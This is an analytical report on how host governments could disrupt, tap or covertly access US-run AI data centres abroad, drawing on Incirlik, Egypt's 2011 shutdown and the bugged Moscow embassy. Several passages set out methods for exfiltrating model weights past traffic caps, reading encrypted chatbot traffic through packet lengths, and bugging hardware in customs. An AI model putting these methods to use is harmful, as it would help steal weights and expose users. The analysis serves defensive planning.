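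The operator would gladly pay for the diesel if the host let it through, so price would not be the main obstacle. At an assumed $1 a litre, fuel for the whole hall would cost about $1.5 million a day. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate for a 100-megawatt site implies that a hall twice that size would earn around $13 million a day when new.

By the same figures, a cut might cost the host little. If the utility charged 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, it would lose about $290,000 a day in sales, roughly one dollar for every 45 that the operator lost. Losing taxes and investors would cost the host more, but a government in the middle of a crisis might not give those losses much weight.

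### Gas turbines on the site

With behind-the-meter gas turbines, the operator would not need the tankers, and the utility could not cut off its power. Turbines can also meet the demand. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses about 460 megawatts of them, nearly twice what the example hall needs.

On-site gas turbines protect the hall against grid failures, and against a utility that cuts the supply or raises the price. An operator with turbines at Incirlik would have kept its power when the mains went off, as long as gas kept arriving. In most places the gas comes through a pipeline that the host owns, licenses or at least polices. At 40% efficiency, the example hall would need about 1.4 million cubic metres of gas a day. Storing several days' supply on site would be difficult and expensive, whereas diesel can be kept in ordinary tanks. The host could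 therefore stop the turbines by closing a valve, almost as surely as it could cut off grid power.

The change in dependence varies with who would have to cooperate in a cut. If a private company supplies the gas from a pipeline that also serves nearby factories, the government has to order that company to cut the supply and may have to explain the order to the factories. If the state owns the gas company and the pipeline has a separate branch for the data centre, one phone call might be enough to stop the gas. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to give priority to AI projects, and could presumably direct them to do the opposite.

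Turbines that can switch to diesel are a better defence, because the host would have to close the pipeline and then wait for the tanks to empty. They also cost more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that AI sites running on their own power often need spare turbines and batteries for reliability, and that this electricity already costs more than grid power in most markets. On-site power also doesn't help if an official has the authority to shut down everything on the site, as firefighters did at Amazon's data centre in the UAE.

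The operator also has to order turbines before a dispute begins. Guantánamo got its first desalination unit within six months of losing its water because the US government already had a working plant that it could take apart and ship. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, however, report waits of two to three years or more for large turbines, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028.

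The host cannot cut off sunlight, and Power Magazine argued after Incirlik that solar panels could keep a base's critical equipment running for longer than deliveries of liquid fuel could. Powering the whole example hall this way would take nearly a gigawatt of panels, if they averaged a quarter of their rated output, plus enough batteries for the night. The panels would cover roughly 20 square kilometres of the host's land. For the 5-megawatt load in the table, about 20 megawatts of panels on roughly 40 hectares would be enough. A large campus could realistically add that much, which would keep the locks and cameras running after the diesel ran out.

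### What a base has that a company lacks

Both bases could bring in supplies without using the host's roads. Guantánamo's tankers delivered an average of about 5 million litres of water a day, more than three times the volume of diesel the example hall would burn daily, so volume would not rule out supplying a hall by sea. But the US Navy controls the harbour at Guantánamo, whereas a company's jetty would be in the host's waters. Even at Incirlik, where the Americans had a runway, the C-5M could land only because Turkey had reopened its airspace.

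Armed American troops guarded the US facilities at Incirlik around the clock. An Air Force sergeant there told the Washington Post that the Turkish police who came to make arrests never searched those facilities or questioned American personnel. The guards were not the only reason, since the police had come for Turkish suspects and Turkey had strong reasons to avoid a fight with an ally. Still, a company's security staff could not keep out police who wanted to search.

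The US military also had spare personnel and did not risk losing customers. It could fly in engineers at a few days' notice, ask personnel to sleep in their offices and send aircraft from other countries at extra cost. A cloud company has engineers elsewhere too, but they need visas, and its contracts may require it to compensate customers for every hour of downtime.

State Department, embassy and military officials all worked to restore power at Incirlik, and the defence secretary, Ash Carter, spoke to his Turkish counterpart on the fourth day. It still took the US government six days to get mains power back at a base owned by a NATO ally. A company can ask the US government for the same help, and one that runs AI systems for American agencies would probably get it quickly. But the two governments might put other disputes ahead of the company's electricity.

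A data-centre operator can move some of its work to another country in minutes if spare machines are available there, whereas an air force has to send aircraft on longer flights with more refuelling. But the work travels over fibre, which the host can also cut.

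## Egypt's order to cut the internet in January 2011, and what a host can do with a data centre's fibre

Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, most of Egypt's internet went offline. Mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak had begun three days earlier, and the government had ordered the country's telecoms companies to disconnect. Vodafone's Egyptian subsidiary was among those that complied. A host that wanted to isolate a US-run data hall would probably work through the same kinds of companies, cables and legal powers, although Egypt's order was not aimed at data centres.

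### Five and a half days offline

Each network on the internet announces which blocks of addresses it can reach, and neighbouring networks pass the announcements on. When a network withdraws its announcements, other networks can no longer route traffic to those addresses. Monitors in many countries record the announcements, so researchers could time the Egyptian shutdown from outside the country.

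Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, counted 2,928 Egyptian address blocks at 22:00 local time on 27 January. More than 200 disappeared over the next two hours, then about 2,500 more in the 20 minutes from 00:12. By 01:30 only 176 (6%) were left. The monitoring company Renesys gave a higher figure of about 3,500 withdrawn routes in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Renesys blog, 2011).

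The shutdown could happen this fast because a few large companies handled Egypt's international connections. Most of the undersea cable circuits, perhaps all of them, also ran to a single building, the Ramses Exchange, which the state telecoms company owned.

The government could also be selective. One provider kept all 83 of its address blocks online until the evening of 31 January, when they disappeared almost simultaneously. Its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks, which led to speculation that the government had spared it on purpose. Cables carrying traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt seemed unaffected, according to a copy of the Renesys post in Infowarrior's *Egypt Leaves the Internet too*. A host could similarly isolate a data hall while still earning fees from cables crossing its territory.

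Some Egyptian networks could still send traffic after they had stopped receiving any. Dainotti and colleagues noticed this because computers infected with a worm kept sending probes out of the country. A data hall in that condition might be able to send an alarm abroad but not receive an instruction to lock its machines.

The networks began to return at 11:29 on 2 February, and more than 2,500 address blocks were back within half an hour.

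### What Vodafone could refuse

Article 67 of Egypt's 2003 telecoms law puts every operator under the direct control of the authorities in circumstances relating to national security, which the government itself defines, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Provision of Real-time Lawful Interception Assistance* (2017), a legal summary that Vodafone supplied. The regulator can order a company to shut down all or part of its network and suspend its licence if it refuses. Staff who ignore a summons can go to prison. Article 68 entitles the company to compensation for its losses.

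On the day of the shutdown, Vodafone cited this law, saying the authorities had the right to issue the order "and we are obliged to comply with it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service* (2011). Marsden (2011), in *Corporate Responsibilities in Times of Civil Unrest*, says the licence agreement gave the government this right, but also quotes a critic who pointed out that Vodafone's contract was not public, so outsiders could not check this.

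Vodafone argued that refusing would have changed little in practice, because the authorities could have closed the network themselves. Had they done so, "it would have taken much longer to restore services", the company said in a statement reproduced in Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011). Vodafone's *Sustainability Report* (2011) adds that the company's employees could have gone to prison and that it had wanted to keep technical control of the network. Voice calls were off for 24 hours and mobile data for five days, and customers' text messaging was still down on 3 February, according to a Reuters story on the Indian technology site CIOL.

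The government sent text messages itself, and a source told Reuters that it had Vodafone switch the network back on just long enough to do so. Satter (2011) reported in *Vodafone: Egypt forced us to send text messages* that one message, which arrived under Vodafone's name, called on "honest and loyal men" to confront "traitors and criminals". Vodafone said it could not change the wording. It complained publicly only on 3 February, after repeated questions from the Associated Press.

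Vodafone did resist once, when the government wanted to advertise a march in support of Mubarak. It would not let the message go out in its name and limited how many people received it. It also told the authorities that future messages must identify whoever had ordered them. There is no public sign that the government punished the company for this, although Mubarak resigned less than two weeks later.

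Critics thought Vodafone could have asked for the order in writing, asked for the reasons, warned its customers or considered leaving the country. Marsden lists these steps but concludes that the company probably had little choice but to shut down the network, because it had 6,000 employees in Egypt, most of them Egyptians, and equipment all over the country. The steps might have embarrassed the government or delayed it by some hours, but none would have kept the network running.

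Egypt's courts took seven years to settle whether the order was lawful. In May 2011 an administrative court fined Mubarak and two of his ministers about $91 million for damaging the economy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mubarak, other former Egypt officials fined $91 million for blocking cellphones, Internet* (2011). According to the Egyptian digital-rights group Masaar, the court found that the shutdown had protected "the regime and its head" and that national security had not been under threat. In 2018 the Supreme Administrative Court cancelled the fines and held that the cut had served the public interest and state security, Egypt Independent reported. A company that sued over a similar order could therefore win at first and lose years later.

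An American data-hall operator might have far fewer local staff than Vodafone did, and engineers abroad could run much of the site. But the host could instead send its order to the telecoms company that carries the hall's traffic, and the operator would have no chance to refuse it.

### Cutting, slowing and rerouting

Encryption does not stop a host from cutting a cable. The host could cut it at the landing station, where an undersea cable comes ashore, or in a duct outside the fence, as effectively as on the site itself.

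Withdrawing public routes, as Egypt's networks did, might be less effective against a large cloud company than against an ordinary business. Large cloud companies often connect their sites through private circuits, which do not depend on local internet providers' route announcements. Customers who reach the hall through those circuits could stay connected. To isolate the hall completely, the host would have to order the operator to disconnect the circuits or have someone unplug them.

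If a host cut a data centre's fibre, the machines would keep running. A training run could continue as long as its data was on site and no fault needed an engineer abroad. A hall running models for users would lose its foreign customers immediately. More seriously, the operator could no longer lock accounts or erase the model weights from another country.

One defence is to set the machines to erase their encryption keys if they lose contact for, say, 12 hours. That would protect the weights, but a long cable fault would also shut the machines down. A host could then stop the computing by cutting the fibre and waiting. If the machines can restart only with keys held in the United States, cutting the links first would also delay the restart after any later power cut.

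Slowing the traffic is less conspicuous than cutting it, but it would hardly affect some data halls. A hall that sends its users a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at about 200 bytes each including addressing and formatting, needs 1.6 gigabits a second. On a link of 100 gigabits a second, the host would have to remove more than 98% of the capacity before users had to wait. Halls that handle video, or that share one training run with another site, need much more capacity, so smaller reductions would slow them.

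Encryption makes it harder for the host to slow only part of the traffic. If the operator sends everything through one encrypted tunnel to its own network abroad, the host can slow the tunnel but cannot pick out a particular customer. Traffic that goes directly over the public internet still shows the addresses at both ends, so the host can single out some of it.

Libya blocked traffic in a less visible way in March 2011. Its address blocks stayed in the world's routing tables during a shutdown of nearly four days, while equipment inside the country discarded almost everything that arrived. Dainotti and colleagues could detect this only by measuring traffic from Libya. They also found a gap in traffic of about an hour and a half on 18 February, a few hours before the first overnight shutdown, and interpret it as a test. An operator that continuously measured its own links might notice a similar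 test.

A host can also reroute traffic through an exchange of its choice. If the equipment at both ends of a link proves its identity with keys the host does not have, the host cannot read or alter the traffic. The operator may be able to detect the detour from the added delay. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in fibre, so an extra 1,000 kilometres each way adds 10 milliseconds to a round trip. A detour across a city that adds 30 kilometres each way would add only 0.3 milliseconds, which an operator could easily mistake for an effect of routine maintenance.

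Users inside the host country are more exposed, because their browsers rely on certificates to tell a real website from an impostor. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government certificate that would have let the state impersonate websites and read the traffic, but browser makers blocked it. A cloud company can protect the links between its own sites by having its machines accept only its own certificates, but it has less control over which certificates a local customer's laptop accepts.

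### Copying traffic and recording it for later

Someone with access to a fibre can insert a splitter, which diverts part of the light and lets the rest continue. The operator may see a small drop in signal strength. If the copying happens at a landing station or exchange, the operator may see no change, because the telecoms company's own equipment receives the light there and can make a second copy. Copying traffic suits covert access much better than the other options because the hall keeps working normally.

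In 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British intelligence agencies had tapped links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. Much of that traffic was unencrypted because the companies regarded the links as private. Large cloud companies have since encrypted the links between their sites. If the encryption is sound and the keys are safe, someone who copies the traffic cannot read it.

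The host may have legal ways around this. According to the Global Network Initiative, Article 64 of Egypt's telecoms law requires telecoms operators to give the armed forces and security agencies access to their equipment, and the regulator must approve any encryption they apply to their services. The local telecoms company's encryption therefore doesn't protect a data centre operator from the host, and the operator has to encrypt traffic inside its own hall before handing it over. Whether a cloud company would need approval for that depends on whether local law treats it as a telecoms provider.

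A host could also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later if a large enough quantum computer is built. Two machines usually begin an encrypted connection by agreeing on a secret key, and the most common methods rest on mathematical problems that such a computer could solve. No publicly known machine can do this yet.

Recording the traffic is cheap for a state. A 100-gigabit-per-second link at full speed carries about 1,080 terabytes a day, which would cost around $22,000 to store at an assumed $20 a terabyte. A host interested only in model weights could keep the large transfers and discard the rest.

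Model weights recorded in 2026 would probably have little commercial value by the late 2030s, when much better models should be available. But customers' questions, especially those from governments, might stay sensitive for decades.

Operators can already protect new traffic, but not traffic the host has already recorded. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published a method of agreeing on encryption keys that should resist quantum computers, and large technology companies have begun using it. An operator can also carry strong keys to the site in person, so that they never cross the fibre.

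### What volume and timing reveal

A listener who cannot read any of the traffic can still measure its volume and timing. Those measurements could show when a hall is busy, when a customer leaves and perhaps when a new model arrives. If the operator copies a training run's regular saves abroad, each save appears as a burst of traffic. A full save of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) might be about 12 terabytes, which would fill a 100-gigabit link for 16 minutes. A listener could estimate the size of the model from the size of the burst.

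Traffic patterns can even reveal some of what an AI conversation says. AI services often send an answer one token at a time, and encryption hides the text but usually not the length of each packet. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University used packet lengths to reconstruct 29% of the AI answers they tested and to infer the topic of 55%. Some providers responded by padding their packets or sending tokens in groups. The attack would be harder on a link that mixes thousands of users in one encrypted tunnel.

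An operator can hide nearly all of this by encrypting at the optical level and sending meaningless data when there is no real traffic, so that a listener sees a constant stream. This works on a private circuit whose capacity the operator has already paid for, but it would be needlessly expensive on connections billed by volume, and it does not help once the traffic reaches the public internet.

### A trillion parameters in 80 seconds

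Suppose a company wants to run a model of a trillion parameters at a foreign site and stores each parameter in one byte. The weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000,000 bits a second = 80 seconds

Real transfers take a little longer, because some of the capacity goes on addressing and error checks. At other speeds, the same file would take:

| Speed | Time to move 1 terabyte |
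|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |

A host therefore gains little by threatening to interrupt a delivery of model weights, because the operator needs the link for only a few minutes. Cutting the link after the weights arrive leaves a working model in the data hall that the operator can't reach.

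The short transfer time also helps the operator. If the operator has a copy of the weights elsewhere, it can erase those at the foreign site when a dispute begins and send them back within minutes when the dispute ends, losing some revenue but no research. Because the transfer is so quick, it also doesn't need to store a valuable model at a foreign site weeks before launch.

A theft that takes 80 seconds leaves most people too little time to read an alert and decide what to do, so the operator has to rely on automatic limits. The hall in the earlier example sends 1.6 gigabits a second to its users, so the operator could cap all outgoing traffic at 2 gigabits a second. A thief using only the spare 0.4 gigabits would then need about five and a half hours. One who added just 1% to the normal traffic, or 16 megabits a second, would need almost six days. That gives the operator time to look for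 unusual files and connections, although a 1% increase could pass for ordinary variation. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind to protect its model weights.

The limits work much less well at a general-purpose cloud site, where customers move backups and video all day. If such a site normally sent a terabit a second, 1% of its traffic would be 10 gigabits a second, enough to copy out the model in 13 minutes. An AI company that rents space inside a large cloud region would need a separate cap on traffic leaving the machines that hold its weights.

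Security teams often look for transfers to suspicious destinations, but a thief working for the host could send the weights to an innocent address, because someone who controls the exchange can copy the traffic on its way. The thief could hide the weights in what look like replies to an ordinary customer, encrypted with a key the host already knows. The thief would still need access to a machine inside the hall, and someone with that access might prefer to carry the weights out on a drive. A memory card the size of a fingernail holds a terabyte, and limits on network traffic would not stop this kind of theft.

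### Who owns the cables in the Gulf

The local arm of Etisalat, the Emirati operator, was one of the companies that had to obey Egypt's order in 2011. Satter noted that the UAE government owned most of the parent company. The parent, now called e&, and du are the UAE's only two national telecoms operators. The Emirates Investment Authority, a federal government fund, has held 60% of e& and just over half of du.

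The two operators also run the UAE's main cable landing stations, many of them around Fujairah on the Gulf of Oman, which cables can reach without passing through the Strait of Hormuz. An American operator in Abu Dhabi can lease capacity from both and use cables that leave in different directions. That protects it if an anchor cuts one cable or a fire damages one station, but the same government controls both suppliers. The two companies have long blocked voice calls on apps such as WhatsApp, so they already have equipment that can recognise and stop particular kinds of encrypted traffic.

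Saudi Arabia has coasts on the Red Sea and the Gulf and more telecoms companies, so an operator there has a wider choice of routes. The largest company, stc, is mostly owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Its subsidiary center3 runs landing stations and data centres. Mobily, the main competitor to stc, also has landing stations, and e& owns about 28% of Mobily. A Saudi official might have to call several companies to isolate a data hall, but they all need licences from the same regulator.

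American technology companies have invested in cables. Google is backing the Raman cable, planned to link Saudi Arabia with Jordan, Oman and India, and Meta leads the 2Africa system, which has a branch planned for the Gulf. Part-ownership gives a company more say over a cable's capacity and equipment, but the cable still has to come ashore, usually at a station run by a locally licensed company, and cross the host's land to reach the data centre.

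In September 2025 several cables broke in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Internet users in the UAE complained of slow connections, and Microsoft warned that traffic through the Middle East on its Azure cloud service would take longer. Microsoft rerouted the traffic and the service stayed up. Rerouting worked because no government was trying to stop the traffic. A host government that wanted to stop it would presumably close the other routes too.

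### Satellites as a fallback

A satellite link avoids the host's ducts and landing stations, but it carries far less than fibre. An ordinary terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, sends perhaps 20 megabits a second. At that speed, copying the 1-terabyte model out of the country would take more than four and a half days. A dozen terminals could cut this to about nine hours if the satellites overhead had enough capacity. No practical number of terminals could carry a large cloud region's normal traffic.

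Satellites are much better suited to keeping control. An order to lock accounts or erase a key takes a few kilobytes, and even a slow link can carry door alarms and still camera images. An operator could cheaply test such a link every day and use it within minutes of the fibre going down.

A satellite link would still need the host's permission, because international radio rules require a licence from the national government for any transmitter on its territory, including a dish on a data centre's roof. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia the telecoms regulators issue these licences, and a government that had ordered the fibre cut could cancel them the same day. The Saudi approval of Starlink that Elon Musk announced in May 2025 covered ships and aircraft, so an operator would need explicit permission for a fixed dish at a data hall. The operator could also use a regional satellite company, but the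 obvious ones have close ties to the hosts. Investors linked to Abu Dhabi control Space42, and Saudi Arabia is the largest shareholder in Arabsat.

An unlicensed terminal would be a poor substitute because customs officers could seize it, inspectors could find it on the roof, and the host would gain a legitimate reason to search the site.

A government can also jam satellite signals. During Libya's first two shutdowns in 2011, Dainotti and colleagues found that traffic from a foreign satellite provider's Libyan customers collapsed at the same time as the state network's, even though the provider's routes stayed up. They think jamming was the probable cause. A little traffic still got through, which might be enough to send an order to erase a key but would not keep customers connected.

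## The US embassy in Moscow: listening devices in a building the host put up

In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet intelligence planted listening devices in the frame of a new American embassy in Moscow during its construction, and in typewriters bound for the old one. The United States stopped work on the new building in 1985, argued for years about what to do with it and opened it in May 2000. Hidden devices like these can work for years, whereas an operator knows within minutes if the host cuts off a site's power or fibre. A data centre faces a similar risk if a company tied to the host builds it, as Khazna is doing at the Abu Dhabi campus, and then returns regularly to service it.

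### A frame cast in Soviet factories

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies in each other's capitals. Under a further agreement in December 1972, the host country would supply the materials and labour for the foundations and structure, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. The Americans could choose the materials for the building's other systems, but Soviet workers would install most of them. The Americans had full control only of the interior finishing of the top four of the eight floors.

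Representative Henry Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, gives three reasons in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* why the State Department accepted Soviet labour. If Americans built in Moscow, the Soviets could bring their own workers to Washington, which would cause security problems there. Soviet workers might also be cheaper, and they had built every other foreign embassy in Moscow. American intelligence agencies believed they could find and neutralise any listening devices.

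The Soviets took much more care over their own new embassy in Washington. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares the two sites:

| | Soviet embassy in Washington | US embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site | Precast parts, made off site with no American supervision |
| Supervision | About 30 people for 100 workers | 20 to 30 people for 600 to 800 workers |
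| Plans | Rooms marked only as office area | Nearly every office identified by name |
| Materials | Full inspection before use | Looser inspection, so as not to delay the work |
| Cameras | Inside and outside the buildings | Soon out of action after various "mishaps" |

After finding listening devices in the walls of their Washington residences, the Soviets X-rayed every piece of steel the night before it was installed, the architect John Carl Warnecke recalled in the Los Angeles Times (1987).

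According to Hyde, a KGB defector named Victor Sheymov told American officials in 1980 that the KGB planned to bug the building in three rounds. It would first put devices in the concrete and steel beams. It would then tunnel to the foundations and, once the walls were up, send listening and video equipment through the building to the top floor. Finally, it would bug furniture and equipment whenever it got the chance.

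According to NZPA's *U.S. knew embassy was being bugged*, Robert Lamb, the State Department's head of diplomatic security, admitted to Congress that supervisors had known about the bugging since 1979. He said they had a strategy for finding the devices, but it fell short because the Soviets had used the building itself as a huge listening device.

On 17 August 1985, when the building was 65% complete, the American project director told the Soviet contractor to stop work. Inspectors then worked around the clock, often in the dark and without heating. They worked in silence in case some of the devices were already active.

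Many findings about the bugs in the embassy building remain secret, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes some of them. The building had bugs where steel beams met, lengths of reinforcing bar that worked as transmitters, and a power source shaped like a bow tie inside a wall. Workers had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse scanners and metal detectors. The Los Angeles Times' *Tiny U.S. Embassy 'Bugs' Called Decoys for Big Ones* reports less certain claims from unnamed sources that the small bugs were there to distract from whole prefabricated sections that could transmit, and that some devices switched on only after a year or two.

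### Demolish it, rebuild the top or live with the bugs

Removing the devices one by one did not work well. The more the inspectors cut out of the beams and columns, the more engineers worried that the building would become unsafe. Hyde (1990), in *Embassy Moscow*, sets out the estimated costs of the other options and the objections to them:

| Option | Estimated cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
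| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | Devices stay in the lower floors |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | Devices stay in the lower floors |
| Demolish the building and reuse the foundations | $270 million | Expensive, and the foundations might hold devices too |
| Finish the building for other uses and add a secure annex | $320 million to $350 million | Needs more land, which could take years to negotiate |

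Security accounted for most of the $270 million, according to *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's audit office. The office building's original budget was $65 million.

Some officials were willing to accept the bugs. Arthur Hartman, ambassador until 1987, argued that the embassy could operate securely despite them, and that eavesdropping even gave him another channel to Soviet leaders. Hyde replied that ordinary office talk reveals quarrels, schedules and personal problems, which help an intelligence service decide whom to recruit. He added that the devices might not wear out, since microphones apparently installed decades earlier in the US consulate in Leningrad still worked. The site was leased for 85 years, so the Soviets could expect to benefit from the devices for a long time.

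President Reagan decided in October 1988 to demolish the building, but Congress would not pay for it. In March 1991 the State Department proposed a compromise it called the "top hat", which would remove the top floor and add three secure ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Three New Stories for U.S. Embassy in Moscow Urged* (1991).

That December the KGB's chairman, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans for the bugging and a case of the devices, hoping the Americans could now finish the building. Strauss told him that people would assume Bakatin had held back a quarter of the bugs. A host's drawings can show where some devices are but not that there are no others, and an operator would have the same difficulty with a builder's plans of a data centre.

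In June 1992 Russia agreed to let Americans finish the building with American materials and to an American design. Starting in January 1997, contractors took the building down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four new floors and a penthouse. The upper floors housed sensitive work, and the lower floors housed public services and other unclassified business. Congress had provided $240 million for the reconstruction, and the whole project cost more than $370 million. The building opened almost 15 years after work had stopped.

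### Typewriters that passed through Soviet customs

Listening devices could also be hidden in an embassy's equipment. In 1983 another government (France, according to Crypto Museum) warned the United States that it had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, decided to replace the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and examine the old machines in the United States, in a project called GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's published history of the project, describes what the agency's technicians found.

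On the evening of 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. When he X-rayed the whole machine, he saw circuits inside a metal bar that looked solid. Technicians eventually found bugs in 16 typewriters, 13 from the Moscow embassy and three from the Leningrad consulate.

A Selectric prints with a rotating ball, and small metal arms move in a different combination for each character. The Soviets had replaced the arms with ones that carried magnets, and sensors in the bar recorded which arms moved. The bug stored up to eight characters, then sent them in a short radio burst on frequencies close to those of local television stations. The Soviets could switch the bugs off remotely when inspectors were present.

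Maneki's shipping records imply that six of the bugs ran on batteries and ten on the typewriter's mains supply. Some of the later battery models had a test point under a screw where someone with a probe could check the charge, which suggests that the designers expected to have access to the machines again. A mains-powered bug needed no return visit and could run for as long as the embassy kept the typewriter plugged in.

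The first bugged typewriter was shipped to Moscow in October 1976, so the operation lasted nearly eight years. But nine of the 13 in Moscow were sent in 1982 or 1984, so most had been in place for less than three years. An inspector examined typewriters in 1978 but missed the bugs because he X-rayed only the motor and power components. The bugs in three of the four machines shipped to Moscow by then ran on batteries, so those components contained nothing unusual.

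Nobody knows how much the Soviets learned, because the State Department destroyed its inventory records every two years and the FBI could not work out who had used which typewriter.

There was no sign that an American had helped. Soviet intelligence most likely fitted the bugs while customs officials held the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could bug each one in half an hour. A security officer who took part in the 1978 inspection recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that the Soviets could not control where a typewriter would end up in the building, so they bugged as many as they could.

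The NSA X-rayed each replacement machine, took it apart for later comparison and sealed it in plastic that the Soviets could not copy. It sent everything as diplomatic cargo, which customs officials may not inspect, in crates with microscopic marks on the staples. Light sensors in the trailers recorded whenever anyone opened a door. As far as the NSA knows, nobody tampered with the shipment. But after the first day of deliveries, the Soviets cut the power to the embassy's lift, saying it was for maintenance, and staff had to carry most of the ten tons by hand.

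### Cleaners, decorators and guards

Maintenance gave the Soviets a third means of access. They redecorated Spaso House, the ambassador's residence, with no American supervisor present. The diplomat George Kennan thought this let them "perfect their wiring of the house". In 1985 the embassy also employed more than 200 Soviet citizens as support staff. An FBI expert told the Senate committee that this was a gift to Soviet intelligence.

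In December 1986 a Marine guard, Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, confessed to helping the KGB. When the committee reported a few months later, it had to assume that Soviet agents had spent hours in the embassy's most sensitive rooms. Military prosecutors soon dropped the charges against another Marine suspected of letting agents in, and the worst fears now look exaggerated. But the committee's criticism of the alarm system is still valid, because the system depended on a single guard and one dishonest person could defeat it.

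### How the United States builds secure offices abroad now

In December 1987 Congress passed Public Law 100-204. It requires the State Department, before starting a major building project at an overseas post, to certify that it has taken adequate steps to secure the construction and that the finished building will protect classified information. The Moscow embassy could open only after officials had certified that it complied with the law.

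The Moscow rebuild also used most of the construction security methods in use today. Its designer and its builder both had top-secret clearances. Construction materials and furniture came from Finland under armed American guard. Intelligence Community Directive 705, issued in 2010, and its technical rules set out a similar system for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

In countries where the spying threat is high, Americans with security clearances build the sensitive areas. Workers without clearances may do other parts of the job under observation. American guards control who and what enters the site, and specialists called construction surveillance technicians watch the workers and look for anything out of place.

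Materials that technicians can fully inspect, for example by X-ray, face less strict controls than those they cannot. Buyers can pick materials that are hard to inspect at random from ordinary stock, without telling the seller where they are going, and keep them under guard until workers install them. A supplier who does not know which items will go to an embassy cannot bug only those.

The rules continue to apply after the building opens. In 1988 the State Department built a facility to inspect and pack the office equipment it sends overseas. It had asked Congress for $15 million for fiscal 1988 to protect such equipment from purchase through repair.

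A company could copy some of this, but a large site would need many supervisors. A campus with 5,000 construction workers would need 1,500 at the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, and 125 to 250 even at the ratio that failed in Moscow. A company also has less time. At Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of nearly $200 million a month, a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt AI site would cost about $2.4 billion in revenue, more than six times the price of the embassy. An operator under that pressure is unlikely to guard the whole site, so it has to decide which parts are most important to guard.

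### Which parts of a data centre touch the halls

Much of what a host company would build and maintain is outside the halls:

| What the host company builds or services | Contact with the hall | What hidden equipment could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fence, roads, fuel tanks, water mains | None | Mostly disruption |
| Substation, transformers, generators | Indirect: they feed the racks | Record the site's total power use, or cut it |
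| Chillers, pumps, cooling towers | Indirect: they carry away the heat | Record the heat load, or stop the cooling |
| Building-control computers | Sensors and valves inside | Open a route into the operator's network, if the two connect |
| Floor, walls and ceiling | Surround the servers | Pick up sound, vibration or radio signals; film screens |
| Power bars and rack power units | Connect directly to the servers | Measure each rack's power use, with a permanent electricity supply |
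| Coolant units and pipes | Liquid passes over the chips | Put a sensor close to the chips |
| Fire detectors, lights, door locks | Inside, with regular service visits | Hide a camera or microphone |

The first three rows matter mainly for disruption. To guard against covert access, the operator should concentrate on the other five, each of which the host can exploit at a different time.

During construction, the riskiest parts are the ones that arrive finished. Data-centre builders like prefabricated parts because they save time, and whole electrical rooms or cooling units may come from a factory. An inspector at the site sees only the outside of these, as the Americans did with the concrete in Moscow.

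An approach like the "top hat" might get round this. The host company could put up the outer shell and the heavy plant, and the operator could use its own crew to build the halls inside, with their own walls, power bars, detectors and locks. A heat exchanger at the boundary would keep the host's water separate from the liquid that reaches the chips. The halls would still draw the host's electricity, although batteries and filters could hide some of the detail of how the racks use it.

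The servers are the main supply-chain concern, since they pass through the host's customs just as the typewriters did, and a company cannot send them as diplomatic cargo. There is also far more to protect than the ten tons of equipment the NSA had to look after. A modern rack of AI chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so a hall with 200 megawatts of computing equipment would need about 1,500 racks weighing 2,100 tonnes.

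Checking a sample of servers may not help much. If someone has tampered with 10 servers out of 10,000, an operator that takes apart 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of picking a bad one. For a 95% chance, it would have to open about 2,600. It would also have to recognise the device, which the 1978 inspector failed to do. Seals, continuous guarding from the factory and a reference X-ray of each model are probably a better use of the money.

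Maintenance may give a host company's engineers good reasons to visit for as long as the site operates. One visit a month adds up to 120 in ten years, and each could last longer than the half hour it took to bug a typewriter. The operator can keep most of these visits outside the halls by putting the equipment that needs regular service there. Inside the halls, it can use its own technicians or escort the host's, who should bring no parts of their own. An escort has to know what the work should look like and understand the equipment well enough to notice, for example, an extra component in a cooling unit.

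### Twenty bits a second

The Moscow comparison is weakest on what listening devices could pick up. An embassy's secrets are mostly speech and paper, and one overheard sentence can reveal a negotiating position. A microphone in a data hall would mostly record fans and pumps.

The typewriter bugs recorded about four bits for each character. A typist working at 60 words a minute types about five characters a second, which gives 20 bits a second. At that rate, a 1-terabyte set of model weights would take about 12,700 years to send. Even a hidden transmitter sending a megabit a second would need about three months, during which the operator could detect the signal.

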